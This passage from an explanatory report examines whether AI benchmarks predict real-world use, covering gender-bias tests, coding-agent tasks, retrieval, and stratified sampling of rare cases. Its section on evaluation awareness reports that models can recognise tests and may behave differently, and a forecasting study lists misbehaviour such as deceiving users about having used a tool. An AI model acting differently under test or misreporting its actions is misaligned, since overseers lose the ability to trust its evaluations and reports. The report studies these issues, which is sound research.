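The study can rule out near-perfect agreement, because four of the nine correlations are negative, and a true correlation of 0.9 would almost never produce a negative result even with seven models. The hand-written tests' failure to pick the least biased model adds little evidence, because the nine comparisons rest on only three choices, one for each measure. The definition of "least biased" is also odd. For skew and stereotype, Lum and colleagues counted the lowest score as the least biased even when it was negative, so a model that wrote about women far more often than men would rank as less biased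 than an even-handed one.

Differences in definition could explain part of the result. The 2025 version reduces this problem by applying the same formula to both kinds of test. In the 2024 version, the stereotype measure compared two different behaviours, and this was the only comparison in either version that involved pronoun schemas. A WinoBias question has a correct answer, while a bedtime story can be about a man or a woman. A model that read every pronoun correctly and with complete confidence would have a stereotype score of 0 on WinoBias, but could still make every nurse in its stories a woman. A weak correlation between WinoBias scores and stereotyping in stories would therefore not mean that WinoBias measures pronoun reading badly.

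The third possibility is that the short tests do fail to predict bias in use. But the writing tasks did not predict each other either, with average correlations of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. If a model's bias in bedtime stories reveals little about its bias in user descriptions, no single test could predict both, however realistic. The short tests may then fail because bias depends on the task, not because they are short or hand-written. These correlations come from at most nine models, though, and are nearly as uncertain as the others. Lum and colleagues also used their own writing prompts, which they say they have not validated as realistic.

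In 2024 they reported "no correspondence" between the two kinds of test. The data better support their 2025 conclusion that there is not yet evidence to justify using the short tests as reliable proxies. Somebody choosing a model to write teaching materials still has good reason not to rely on the short tests, because anyone recommending a proxy should have to show that it works.

### Later studies

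Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes that Google and Anthropic have used on their models. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) turns BBQ's situations into story openings for models to continue, and reports that the stories and the multiple-choice answers gave inconsistent results.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varied how models could answer the same questions. On questions whose text supplied the answer, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed significant bias when it picked from a list or used a rating scale, but almost none when it answered freely. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored near zero on these questions both when it picked from a list and when it answered freely, so the effect of format differed between models. This comparison is better evidence than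 a low correlation between unrelated tasks, because the subject matter stayed the same. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) addresses similar concerns with a human-checked set of open questions designed to better resemble real use.

Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025), in *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, worked around the shortage of models by changing the behaviour of three that accept spoken questions. They trained the models to prefer stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neutral answers on one multiple-choice test, then checked whether the change carried over to a second test and to longer tasks such as giving career advice and writing stories.

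One model learned to give the anti-stereotypical answer at least 99% of the time on the test it was trained on. After training on the researchers' new test, it gave that answer on the older test more often for male voices (59%, up from 50%) and less often for female voices (41%, down from 43%). In the longer tasks, some ratings moved modestly in the intended direction and others moved the wrong way. The study used only 20 voices per task, so it could easily have missed small effects.

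The training may also have taught the models how to answer a multiple-choice test without changing what they associate with men and women. One model, trained to answer that the person's identity could not be determined, replied "None of the above" to more than 70% of the questions on the other test, although that was not an option. A developer could therefore train a model to pass a bias test without much changing the stories it writes. This does not show how informative the same test is for a model that nobody has trained to pass it. A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which a short test of gender bias closely predicted bias in longer writing, and none that repeated the comparison by Lum and colleagues with enough models to detect a moderate correlation.

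## How can a benchmark be checked against real use?

Lum and colleagues used bedtime stories and English exercises, which were more realistic than a one-line template, but the researchers made up those prompts too. Checking whether a test resembles real use requires comparing it with a record of what people ask systems to do. Most benchmark papers include no comparison with any realistic setting.

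### What benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed one. Twenty-nine experts divided the papers among themselves and answered the same 21 questions about each.

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
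| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Wrote at least some new items by hand | 43.3% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were for abilities whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness. The figure for construct validity comes from a lenient count, which includes papers that only suggested their design captured what users want.

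About one benchmark in eight consisted entirely of material that happened to be available, which can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model's score on it does not predict how the model would do with larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate. When two experts read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also misses benchmarks that companies publish without going through a conference.

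Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist, which asks the makers of a benchmark to do eight things:

1. Define the ability, state what the test leaves out, and score the parts of the ability separately.
2. Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the weaknesses of any older dataset they reuse, and compare scores on the old and new versions.
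5. Check whether models have trained on the items, and keep some items unpublished.
6. Report sample sizes and uncertainty.
7. Study the errors that systems make.
8. Justify the test as a measure of the ability.

The third item concerns content validity. A test has content validity if its questions cover all the important parts of the ability it measures. GAP contains no "it" or "they", so it has poor content validity as a test of pronouns in general, though not as a test of "he" and "she". A test has predictive validity if its scores predict how well systems will do in real use. A narrow test can still have predictive validity if systems that do well on the pronouns it includes also do well on the ones it omits.

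The checklist calls for a justification based on real applications, but not for a test of whether the scores predict anything. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the real-world results the scores are supposed to represent.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tested how well commonsense benchmarks, the family that includes Winograd schemas, predict models' performance on tasks that depend on what a speaker means. It controlled for model size, model family and performance on other benchmarks. Some benchmarks were much better predictors than others. Reworked versions ranked the models much as the originals had and did not predict substantially better, so fixing a benchmark's items does not necessarily make it better at predicting performance on other tasks.

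### Searching for a particular use

Someone with a use in mind can look for benchmark items that match it, but these can be hard to find because items rarely include a description of what they test. The text of a WinoGrande item, for example, contains no mention of pronouns or coreference.

In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that works around this. The user describes a use in ordinary words, and a language model writes three sample questions to test it. The tool then uses embeddings to find the items most similar to these samples among about 70,000 from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. Finally, a language model removes items that are plainly off-topic.

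When Diddee and colleagues searched benchmarks for items about writing a function in Python, 87% of the results were relevant, compared with only 10% for the same request in Go, another programming language. A programming score averaged over these benchmarks is therefore much better evidence about Python than about Go. Story genres differed less, with 76% of the results relevant for fantasy and 52% for historical fiction.

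A language model also rated the relevance of the results, and its ratings only roughly matched people's. Ten practitioners made 4,260 relevance judgements and often disagreed with one another, mostly over whether an item was fully or partly relevant. For uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, the model's ratings averaged 0.88 out of 1, while the practitioners' averaged 0.58. Errors of that size could explain the difference between fantasy and historical fiction, but probably not the difference between Python and Go.

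The search works only if the user knows what to look for. A person who never thinks of singular "they" will not discover that a pronoun benchmark lacks it. Even a thousand relevant items might be unlike the requests people make.

### Comparing test prompts with real requests

A benchmark can be checked by comparing it with a collection of real requests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared 9,089 real user queries with AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether a model will refuse. Kaur measured the similarity between texts in two ways, by the words they share and by their embeddings.

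The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by the first measure and 0.19 by the second. Their similarity to the real queries was 0.057 and 0.055. The benchmarks therefore cover a narrow range of requests that differs from ordinary use.

The benchmarks' makers would hardly be surprised by this difference, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. Any narrow set of requests would also look unlike a varied one, because even two real queries picked at random may have little in common. Kaur points out that the benchmarks could still closely resemble real attackers' requests, but knows of no large public collection of such requests to check them against.

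Text similarity also doesn't show whether scores would differ. The two versions of the trophy sentence share every word but one, yet a program can easily get only one of them right. Football reports and court reports share little vocabulary, but a program might resolve the pronouns in both equally well. Kaur's formal argument is rightly limited to the claim that a perfect score on one set of prompts puts no upper bound on the failure rate for another, unless there is some reason to think the two are linked.

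For pronouns, it would make more sense to compare features likely to affect the answer, such as the number of names in a passage or the distance to the antecedent. Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz compared such features between the masculine and feminine passages in GAP and checked how much the differences changed the scores.

### Rewriting the items as users would

Another way to measure the effect on scores is to keep the task and change how the request is worded. Programming suits this method because a computer can check the answers. A coding agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files. SWE-bench and its successors give the agent a real software project and a report of a fault or missing feature, then run tests on its code. The reports are attested text from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but programmers wrote them for other programmers rather than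 for an agent.

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, compared 1,229 of these reports with the opening requests from 718 real sessions with coding agents. They found that 88% of the real requests contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with a few incidental details, compared with 7% of the benchmark reports. The real requests were also mostly casual, while nearly all the reports were formal.

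The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the contents of each report into types, such as the problem, the desired behaviour and the steps that reproduce the fault. It also rewrote the text in the casual style of the real requests, but left code and error messages unchanged. The researchers then kept only the types of information that users normally give, in the proportions found in the real sessions. The software, the task and the tests stayed the same.

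All seven models tested solved fewer of the 381 tasks after this change. The average drop was 6.4 percentage points, and the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The success rate fell by an average of 9.1 points for faults and 3.7 points for new features.

Kim and colleagues also changed one thing at a time for four of the models. Casual wording alone made no consistent difference. In fault reports, leaving out what the program should do lowered scores by 8.0 points on average, while leaving out the steps to reproduce the fault, the details of the user's computer and all incidental information together lowered them by only 1.8 points.

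The 6.4 points may overstate the effect on the benchmarks as a whole. To make every combination possible, Kim and colleagues used only the reports that contained every type of information, about a third of them. These reports had more information that could be removed than a typical report does. The agents also had to work from a single message and could not ask a developer about the desired behaviour, as they could in real use. The study did not include the leading models of the time.

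The evidence that realistic requests change the ranking is weaker than the evidence for the drop. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but it finished only half a point ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus, and scores varied by more than that between runs. Kim and colleagues report a significant shift of 3.7 points in the gap between these two models, but the success rates they list imply a shift of only 1.5.

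### Running systems on both kinds of question

To find out whether a benchmark asks about things users seldom need, researchers have to collect real questions and run the same systems on them, because rewriting cannot reveal this. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, did this for a chatbot that answers students' questions at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology by looking up web pages and documents.

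Developers often test such systems on questions that a language model has generated from the documents. Kucia and Gawlik generated 1,851 questions this way and also collected 322 from 89 students by asking what they had recently needed to know. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions averaged 6.8 and included one that read only "Timetable?"

The table shows how often the right page was among the five that each method returned. The students' column covers the 165 questions that had a right page.

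| Method | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always return the five most requested pages | 23.3% | 54.5% | |
| Embeddings, first database | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Embeddings, second database | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Embeddings and keywords, second database | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

On the generated questions, every search system did far better than the rule that ignores the question, but none beat it on the students' questions. Students kept asking about the same few things, and the academic calendar alone was the right page for a quarter of their questions. Their questions were spread over 53 pages, compared with 165 for the generated questions.

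The search systems are still useful, because the rule is no help to students who need any other page. But a score of about 54% on the real questions is poor evidence that a system can search. Without the simple rule to compare against, we couldn't tell how much of the score came from the popularity of a few pages. The rules that Webster and colleagues tried on GAP served the same purpose.

Adding keywords gave the best score on the generated questions, but on the students' questions it did slightly worse than embeddings alone. Kucia and Gawlik call this an inverted ranking. The difference on the students' questions is three out of 165, which is too few to show that keywords do harm. But the lead of almost five points on generated questions brought no visible benefit on real ones, and adding keywords made each search take about a second longer.

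The students wrote their questions in a survey, where they may have written less than they would to a chatbot, and questions from the same student are not independent. The generated questions came from one tool with its default settings, so better instructions might have produced a closer match to the students' questions.

Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launching a system. By the usual formula, an accuracy near 50% measured on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a 30-point drop like the ones they found, but not to choose between two similar systems.

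### The mix of easy and hard items

A benchmark can cover the right subjects but have a different mix of easy and hard items than real use does. Suppose Models C and D both get 95% of easy items right, but Model C gets 50% of hard items right and Model D gets 70%.

| | Easy items | Hard items | Model C | Model D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 90% | 10% | 90.5% | 92.5% | 2 points |
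| Real use | 50% | 50% | 72.5% | 82.5% | 10 points |

The benchmark makes the models look nearly equal, although Model D would make far fewer errors in use. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, by Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), gives a general account of this. Let each item have a difficulty *z* between 0 and 1, and let Δ(*z*) be Model D's accuracy minus Model C's on items of that difficulty. For a benchmark of *n* items,

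gap on the benchmark = (Δ(z₁) + Δ(z₂) + … + Δ(zₙ)) ÷ n

The gap in use is the same kind of average, taken over the difficulties of real requests. Sun and colleagues prove that

difference between the two gaps ≤ L × W

Here *L* is the fastest rate at which Δ changes with difficulty. *W* is the average distance items would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn the benchmark's mix into the mix in real use.

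If the easy items in the example are at 0.2 and the hard ones at 0.8, Model D's lead grows by 20 points over a distance of 0.6. If it grows evenly, *L* is 33.3. To match real use, 40% of the items would have to move by 0.6, so *W* is 0.24. The product is 8 points, which equals the difference between the gaps of 2 and 10. If the gap in use is larger than *L* × *W*, the same model must lead on the benchmark.

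Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulty for 25 benchmarks from the results of models that varied widely in ability. In ten of the benchmarks, items would have to move an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty scale to be spread evenly from easy to hard. Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread when nothing is known about the intended use, but real requests may be mostly easy, so these ten benchmarks could still represent real use.

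Difficulty alone also can't explain every change in ranking. The formula used to estimate difficulty assumes that success depends on a model's ability minus the item's difficulty. The more capable model would then have the better chance on every item, so a different mix of items could widen or narrow its lead but never reverse it. Maverick and Llama 3.1 swapped ranks between schemas and real text, so the two kinds of test must differ in more than difficulty.

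### When a model can tell that it is a test

Constructed prompts may also be recognisable as tests, and a model that recognises one may behave differently. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or from ordinary use. For each group of conventional tests, it classed between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning mostly referred to obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were largely homework or users trying out the model.

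*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts from 13 benchmarks apart from public records of real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, a model rated the benchmark transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three companies' model families studied, the newest model did best.

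*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of clue that can reveal a test to a model: a rigid format such as multiple choice, familiarity with a particular benchmark, and context suggesting that a certain skill is being tested. As the title indicates, larger models depend less on format and more on context. Changing a test's format may therefore not be enough to disguise it.

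These experiments measure whether a model can spot a test when asked, and it may notice less unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines models' internal activity instead of asking them. In all six models, a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones fairly well. But that doesn't show that the models act on the difference.

These comparisons can also pick up irrelevant differences. Li and colleagues found that conversations written by one Claude model looked more like real use to every model they asked. Researchers who take their tests from one model and their real conversations from another may therefore partly be measuring the difference in style between the two models.

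Whether a model recognises a test sentence probably matters more for some tests than for others. A model that recognises a WinoBias sentence might avoid a stereotype that it would follow in a bedtime story. A model that always tries to answer correctly has less reason to behave differently on an ordinary schema, but if it recognises the trophy sentence, it might remember the answer.

### Forecasts from real conversations

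Williams and colleagues built a test that avoids most of these signs, because the prompts come from real users:

1. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed details that could identify the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. They had the new model write the next reply.
3. Another model counted how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about having used a tool.
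4. They treated these rates as a forecast, and compared them with the rates in real conversations after the new model's release.

The fourth step is to test directly whether benchmark results predict results in real use. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates.

When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the new method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests cover only some of the categories and use real prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. In the categories they cover, those tests predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the new method. GPT-5.2 also rarely identified the simulated conversations as tests.

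Forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. Across categories and releases, they correlated at 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, but much of that may be because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the new method did no better overall than simply assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, although it was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the working product, which they may be able to fix.

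For pronouns, the same approach would use passages from documents that people had asked a system to translate or summarise. The difficulty would be marking the answers.

### What usage data leaves out

Records of real use are private, and the exclusions that protect users also change the sample. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allowed it. For their main forecasts, they also left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. People who want to know who "they" refers to in a long contract will often attach the contract, so such a sample would contain few of their questions.

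Outsiders can't use even that sample. Their best option is a public collection such as WildChat, whose contributors agreed to publication in return for free access to a chatbot in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful, but WildChat's contributors may differ from other users, and their requests are now several years old.

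Real requests also come without correct answers. Almost half of the Warsaw students' questions had no page to score against, because they were too vague or depended on personal or changing information. Leaving them out biases the test towards questions that are easy to check. Every question about the academic calendar had a page, but only 30% of those about courses and electives did. Pronouns in private messages pose a similar problem, because a stranger may not know who "she" is. If researchers keep only the messages that strangers can understand, they may lose many of the ambiguous pronouns they wanted to study.

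Finally, people stop asking for things that a system does badly. If a translation program keeps calling a female professor "he", its users may learn to repeat her name instead of writing "she", or stop translating biographies. The program's records would then contain few of the pronouns it gets wrong, and a test built from those records would overstate its accuracy. People might make those requests again with a more capable program, and Williams and colleagues warn that past conversations may not match how people will use a stronger model. A survey like the one in Warsaw is less affected by this problem, because the students described what they needed before they had a chatbot.

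## How can a test cover rare cases without misstating how common they are?

Hard pronouns are as rare in real requests as in a general corpus, so a test built from real requests contains few of them. Researchers can collect extra hard cases, but then the share of hard cases in the test reflects their choices rather than how common those cases are in real text. Stratified sampling, a standard method in opinion surveys, corrects for this. Researchers sample each group of cases at a different rate, record the rates, and use them to weight the groups when calculating the average.

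### Sampling at one rate and averaging at another

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the target population into strata, and find the share *f* of the population that each one makes up.
2. Draw a random sample from each stratum, making the samples of rare strata as large as necessary.
3. Report the system's accuracy *a* on each stratum separately.
4. Multiply each accuracy by its stratum's real share, and add up the results.

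The last step is the earlier formula for overall accuracy, applied to estimates. For two strata, as *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) sets out for any number of them,

variance of the estimated overall accuracy = f₁²a₁(1 − a₁) ÷ n₁ + f₂²a₂(1 − a₂) ÷ n₂

where *n* is the number of items sampled from a stratum. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and 1.96 standard errors make the usual 95% margin.

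Suppose researchers can label 1,000 pronouns to test System A from the earlier example, which gets 97% of ordinary pronouns and 50% of the ambiguous 2% right. If they label 500 ordinary pronouns and 500 ambiguous ones, the plain average is 73.5%, which doesn't reflect the system's accuracy on real text. Weighting the two scores by each type's share of real text, 98% and 2%, gives 96.06%.

The same calculation can be done item by item. In a population of 100,000 pronouns, the 500 sampled ambiguous ones represent all 2,000 ambiguous pronouns, so each counts as four. The 500 sampled ordinary ones represent the other 98,000, so each counts as 196.

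The choice of sample sizes affects the two scores differently:

| How the 1,000 items are chosen | 95% margin on ambiguous pronouns | Standard error of the overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random, giving about 20 ambiguous | 22 points | 0.62 points |
| 56 ambiguous, 944 ordinary | 13 points | 0.56 points |
| 200 ambiguous, 800 ordinary | 6.9 points | 0.60 points |
| 500 ambiguous, 500 ordinary | 4.4 points | 0.75 points |

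An even split makes the score on ambiguous pronouns five times as precise and the overall accuracy only slightly less precise. The ordinary stratum loses almost half its items, but its standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. A test with up to about 250 ambiguous items measures overall accuracy at least as precisely as a random sample would.

The second row uses Neyman allocation, which samples each stratum in proportion to its size times the spread of its results. This gives the most precise estimate of overall accuracy for a fixed budget, but it requires a good estimate of the spread before anyone has labelled the items. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested it on image classifiers, using a model's own confidence to predict where it would make mistakes.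 When the predictions were poor, Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than a plain random sample. Sampling each stratum in proportion to its size never did worse than a plain random sample, and on some tasks it was about ten times as efficient. They recommend this proportional method as the default, which is good advice for measuring an average but leaves a 2% stratum with only 20 items.

The researchers also need to know what share of pronouns in real text are ambiguous. If the share were 4% and they assumed 2%, they would report an accuracy of 96.1% when the true figure was 95.1%. To estimate the share, they can take a separate random sample and sort the pronouns into ambiguous and ordinary, without working out what each one refers to. A sample of 1,000 would be enough here, since uncertainty about the share would raise the standard error of the overall accuracy only from 0.75 to 0.78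 points.

### Keeping the two samples apart

*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates frequency from difficulty in a test based on real conversations between ten people and an AI companion. Its rare case is a message that the companion can answer properly only by using information from outside the current conversation. Such messages made up 40 of a random sample of 1,169, or 3.4%.

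They therefore added a second sample enriched with such messages to study what systems do when the past matters, but they took the frequency, 3.4%, from the random sample alone. Pooling the two samples would have suggested a rate of 11% (167 of 1,533 messages). Even the 3.4% describes a narrow population, because two of the ten relationships account for 73% of all the messages.

They also included 434 messages that needed nothing from the past, because a test made up only of cases where memory helps can't detect a system that brings up the past too often. A test in which every pronoun is ambiguous has the same weakness, since a system that treated all pronouns as ambiguous would lose no points for it.

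Any report of an average should state whether it uses the sample's proportions or the population's. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) drew 999 conversation segments from a population of 18,383. One rare type made up 3.6% of the population but a third of the sample. The paper requires every pooled average to be labelled as weighted or unweighted, because only a weighted average describes the full population.

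### What a search pattern misses

The example so far assumes someone can sort every pronoun into the right stratum. In practice, researchers usually find rare cases with a search pattern, as in GAP and KnowRef, and they miss the cases that don't fit the pattern.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show that a filter can have high accuracy and still miss most toxic comments. They built a simple filter from the ten words that best predicted toxic comments and ran it on about 1.7 million comments from news sites. It removed 57,000 comments, of which 58% were toxic, but this was only a third of the roughly 100,000 toxic comments in the data. Its accuracy was still nearly 95% because most comments were harmless.

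An imperfect pattern need not distort the overall average. Researchers can divide the text into two strata, the text that matched the pattern and the text that didn't, and count the size of each exactly. Ambiguous pronouns that the pattern missed are in the unmatched stratum, and a random sample of that stratum will include them at their natural rate.

The score on ambiguous pronouns is less certain. Suppose a pattern finds half of them and a system gets 50% of those right. If nobody knows how the system does on the other half, its true accuracy on ambiguous pronouns could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. The margin of 4.4 points covers only sampling error among the cases the pattern found.

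Reweighting can't fix this, just as it couldn't restore the pronouns that GAP excluded. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which deliberately samples where language models are likely to fail, states that an estimate of the failure rate is unbiased only if every case that could fail has some chance of selection. Researchers therefore have to sample some of the rejected text as well.

### Sampling the rejected text

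Lawyers searching millions of documents for evidence have the same problem. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) examines the usual solution, in which people label a random sample of the documents the search returned and another of those it rejected. They use the number of relevant documents in each sample to estimate the total in the set it came from. From the two totals, they calculate the search's recall, which is the share of all relevant documents that it returned.

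In Webber's example, a search returns 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and rejects 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. The true recall is 25%. With 100 documents sampled from each group, the method overestimates recall, giving 31% on average. About one time in 20, the sample of rejected documents contains nothing relevant, and the estimate is 100%. Webber points out that this gives people checking their own search a bad incentive to take a smaller sample, because it is less likely to include a relevant document that the search missed.

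Large samples solve the problem but require a lot of labeling. If missed cases make up a share *p* of the rejected text, estimating *p* to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* labels.

| Share of the rejected text that is missed cases | Items to label |
|---|---|
| 4.1%, as with the toxic comments | 2,250 |
| 1% | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 |

Most of these labels would show only that the item was not a missed case. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that people in the legal setting often consider a random sample too expensive if it is used only to estimate recall.

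An easier aim is to show that few missed cases remain. *SemReuse* (2026) shows that if at least *A* of *M* rejected items are missed cases, the chance that a random sample of *m* rejected items contains none of them is at most (1 − A/M)ᵐ. If researchers check about 3,000 randomly chosen rejected items and find no missed cases, they can be 95% confident that missed cases make up less than 0.1% of the rejected items. But 0.1% of a million items is 1,000, so if the pattern found only 1,000 cases, its recall could still be as low as about 50%.

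Wei and colleagues reduced the number of labels needed by applying stratified sampling to the rejected comments. They trained a language model to score how likely each comment was to be toxic, grouped the comments by score, and labelled a few in each group. They then concentrated the remaining labels in the groups where the results varied most. The best versions of this method needed about half as many labels as a plain random sample. A poor model would waste labels but would not bias the estimate, because people decide whether each sampled comment is toxic.

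### Searching with a language model

Some rare constructions are hard to find even with a good pattern. "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino" means that the foam moved, although "sneeze" is not a verb of motion. "I would take that into account" has the same grammatical structure, but nothing moves. Weissweiler, Köksal and Schütze searched Reddit comments for sentences like the first (*Hybrid Human-LLM Corpus Construction and LLM Evaluation for Rare Linguistic Phenomena*, 2024). They used a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, to select sentences with this structure. They then used GPT-3.5 to classify whether something moved in each one, and a person checked every sentence it accepted.

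GPT-3.5 classified 20,408 sentences and accepted 1,303, of which 632 were real examples. Without it, people would have had to read all 20,408. But on a set of 504 sentences labelled in advance, the same prompt recognised only half of the real examples. If the same was true in the full search, GPT-3.5 rejected about as many real examples as it found.

The researchers chose this prompt because it had a low cost per confirmed example:

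cost per example = (model fees + cost of human checks) ÷ real examples found

The formula does not penalize missed examples, which is reasonable for someone collecting examples from almost unlimited text. But anyone who wants to know how common the construction is, or how well systems handle it in general, should also consider recall. By their figures, a GPT-4 prompt would have found 82% of the examples. For every 1,000 examples, it would have added about $15 in fees but left people 84 fewer sentences to check.

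Searching this way can also make a test too easy, because it leaves out the sentences that GPT-3.5 failed to recognise, which are probably harder for similar models. The models of the time still did badly on the collected sentences, and the best of them passed only 70%. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) is more positive about a different family of rare constructions.

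Weissweiler and colleagues advise against simply asking a model to write examples, because its examples would be less varied than real ones. Invented examples also have no known frequency, so no weighting can turn a score on them into an error rate for real text.

Newer models have made it practical to label every candidate. Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2025), in *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, used GPT-5 to label 143,933 lines containing forms of the verb "consider", from two centuries of American English. The work took under 60 hours and cost about $104 in fees, and the labels were at least 98% accurate in checks on random samples. Ambiguous pronouns are nearly as easy to search for as a single verb, because English has few pronouns and a program can find every one.

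But 98% accuracy is less impressive when the cases are rare. Suppose a model labels a million pronouns, 20,000 of them ambiguous, and is right 98% of the time on both ambiguous and ordinary pronouns. It will correctly flag 19,600 ambiguous pronouns and wrongly flag 19,600 ordinary ones, so ambiguous pronouns will appear to make up 3.9% of the total instead of 2%. People would have to check the flagged pronouns, or a random sample of them, along with a sample of the rest. With those checks, this method can estimate both how common ambiguous pronouns are and how well a system handles them.

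### Using translations as labels

Existing translations can sometimes replace human annotators. English uses "it" for any object, but German needs "er", "sie" or "es", depending on the noun's gender. *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production* (Wicks and Post, 2023) uses a program to find such cases in film and television subtitles. The program matches "it" to the pronoun in the human translation, runs a coreference resolver to find the noun that "it" refers to, and checks that the translated noun has the same gender as the pronoun.

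It found 147,000 such pronouns in 22.5 million lines of English and German subtitles, or about 0.7 per 100 lines. The researchers checked 100 of the English–French examples by hand and found 92 correct and three doubtful.

Testing on equal numbers of pronouns of each gender is a good way to find out whether a translation system uses context. The commercial system DeepL chose the right German pronoun 48% of the time when given one sentence alone, and 73% of the time when also given up to five earlier sentences. Because the sample was balanced by gender, these scores don't measure how often DeepL is right on ordinary subtitles.

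The number of examples found is also a poor guide to how common such pronouns are. Wicks and Post's program accepted only half of the 12,000 examples in an earlier German set, which other researchers had collected by a similar method. Many of the rejected examples used "it" to refer to nothing in particular, as in "It was your duty." The rate also depends on the kind of text. In English–German news tests, the program found such pronouns in about 2% of lines, three times the rate in subtitles.

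If the resolver picks the wrong noun for one of the hardest pronouns, the gender check will often fail and the program will discard the example. The finished set is therefore likely to contain too many pronouns that resolvers already get right.

### Small edits to real sentences

Researchers can get hard cases by editing existing test items as well as by gathering more real text. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small changes to items in ten existing tests, usually so that the right answer changed. In one passage, the secret agent Matt Helm must stop the sinister Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". Changing the phrase to "even though he is armed with spy gadgets" means that Tung-Tze has the gadgets instead of Helm.

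An original item and its edited versions make up a contrast set. On a reading test that requires resolving coreference, a model's F1 fell from 70.5 on the originals to 55.4 on the edited items, while people's fell only from 95.2 to 88.4. The model got every item right in 30% of the sets. For most of the ten tests, an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 items required roughly 17 to 50 hours of expert work.

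These edits can show how often a system fails when one detail changes, but not how often people write the edited version. If the originals were a random sample of real ambiguous pronouns, the share of sets a system got completely right would give some information about that population, but it would also depend on which edits the experts chose. Gardner and colleagues accept that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power", meaning they can expose a weakness but cannot prove there is none.

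### Who decides how much an error matters?

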